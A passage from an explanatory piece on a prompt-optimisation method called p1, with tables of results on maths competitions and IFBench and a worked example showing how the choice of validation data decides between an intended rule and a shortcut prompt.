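| Four chosen | 4 points | 48.2% | 55.7% |
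| Best-ranked pair | 21 points | 54.0% | 62.2% |
| Another top-ranked pair | 9 points | 50.1% | 57.2% |
| One question | 7 points | 45.0% | 51.3% |

Gao and colleagues measured transfer and found that the prompt from the best pair also raised scores on two rounds of another competition, HMMT, by 4.7 and 1.5 points, and helped a larger model of the same family. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the best pair raised scores by only 1 to 2 points on most tests and slightly lowered the score on one. All of these tests were competition mathematics, so they do not show whether the prompt would help on other kinds of task.

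The successful prompt tells the model to think aloud, follow up its doubts and skip no steps. Two questions can be enough to find a general habit like that, if they respond clearly to it. On IFBench, with its many unfamiliar constraints, small sets did worse:

| Training questions | Gain in training | IFBench test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.0% |
| 64 | 15 points | 39.5% |
| 16 | 18 points | 37.4% |
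| 4 | 25 points | 35.7% |
| 1 | 38 points | 35.4% |

A small chosen set therefore seems to help when one habit improves most answers and noise would otherwise hide the benefit. It narrows coverage when the task has many separate requirements, because no two examples can represent them all. It also doesn't reduce labelling, since p1 has to score prompts on all 30 questions before choosing two.

p1 looks for questions that separate the candidate prompts, but it has no means of telling which candidate deserves to win. In the shop, suppose the search has written both the intended rule and the shortcut, and their errors are unrelated. On 1,000 form messages, the two prompts would give different labels about 68 times. The shortcut would be right in 49 of these cases, mostly because the target model sometimes misapplies the intended rule. On 1,000 chat messages they would differ about 500 times,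 and the intended rule would be right in 475. If the staff labelled 20 of those chat messages and added them to the 200 validation messages from the forms, the intended rule would lead by about 209 to 197.
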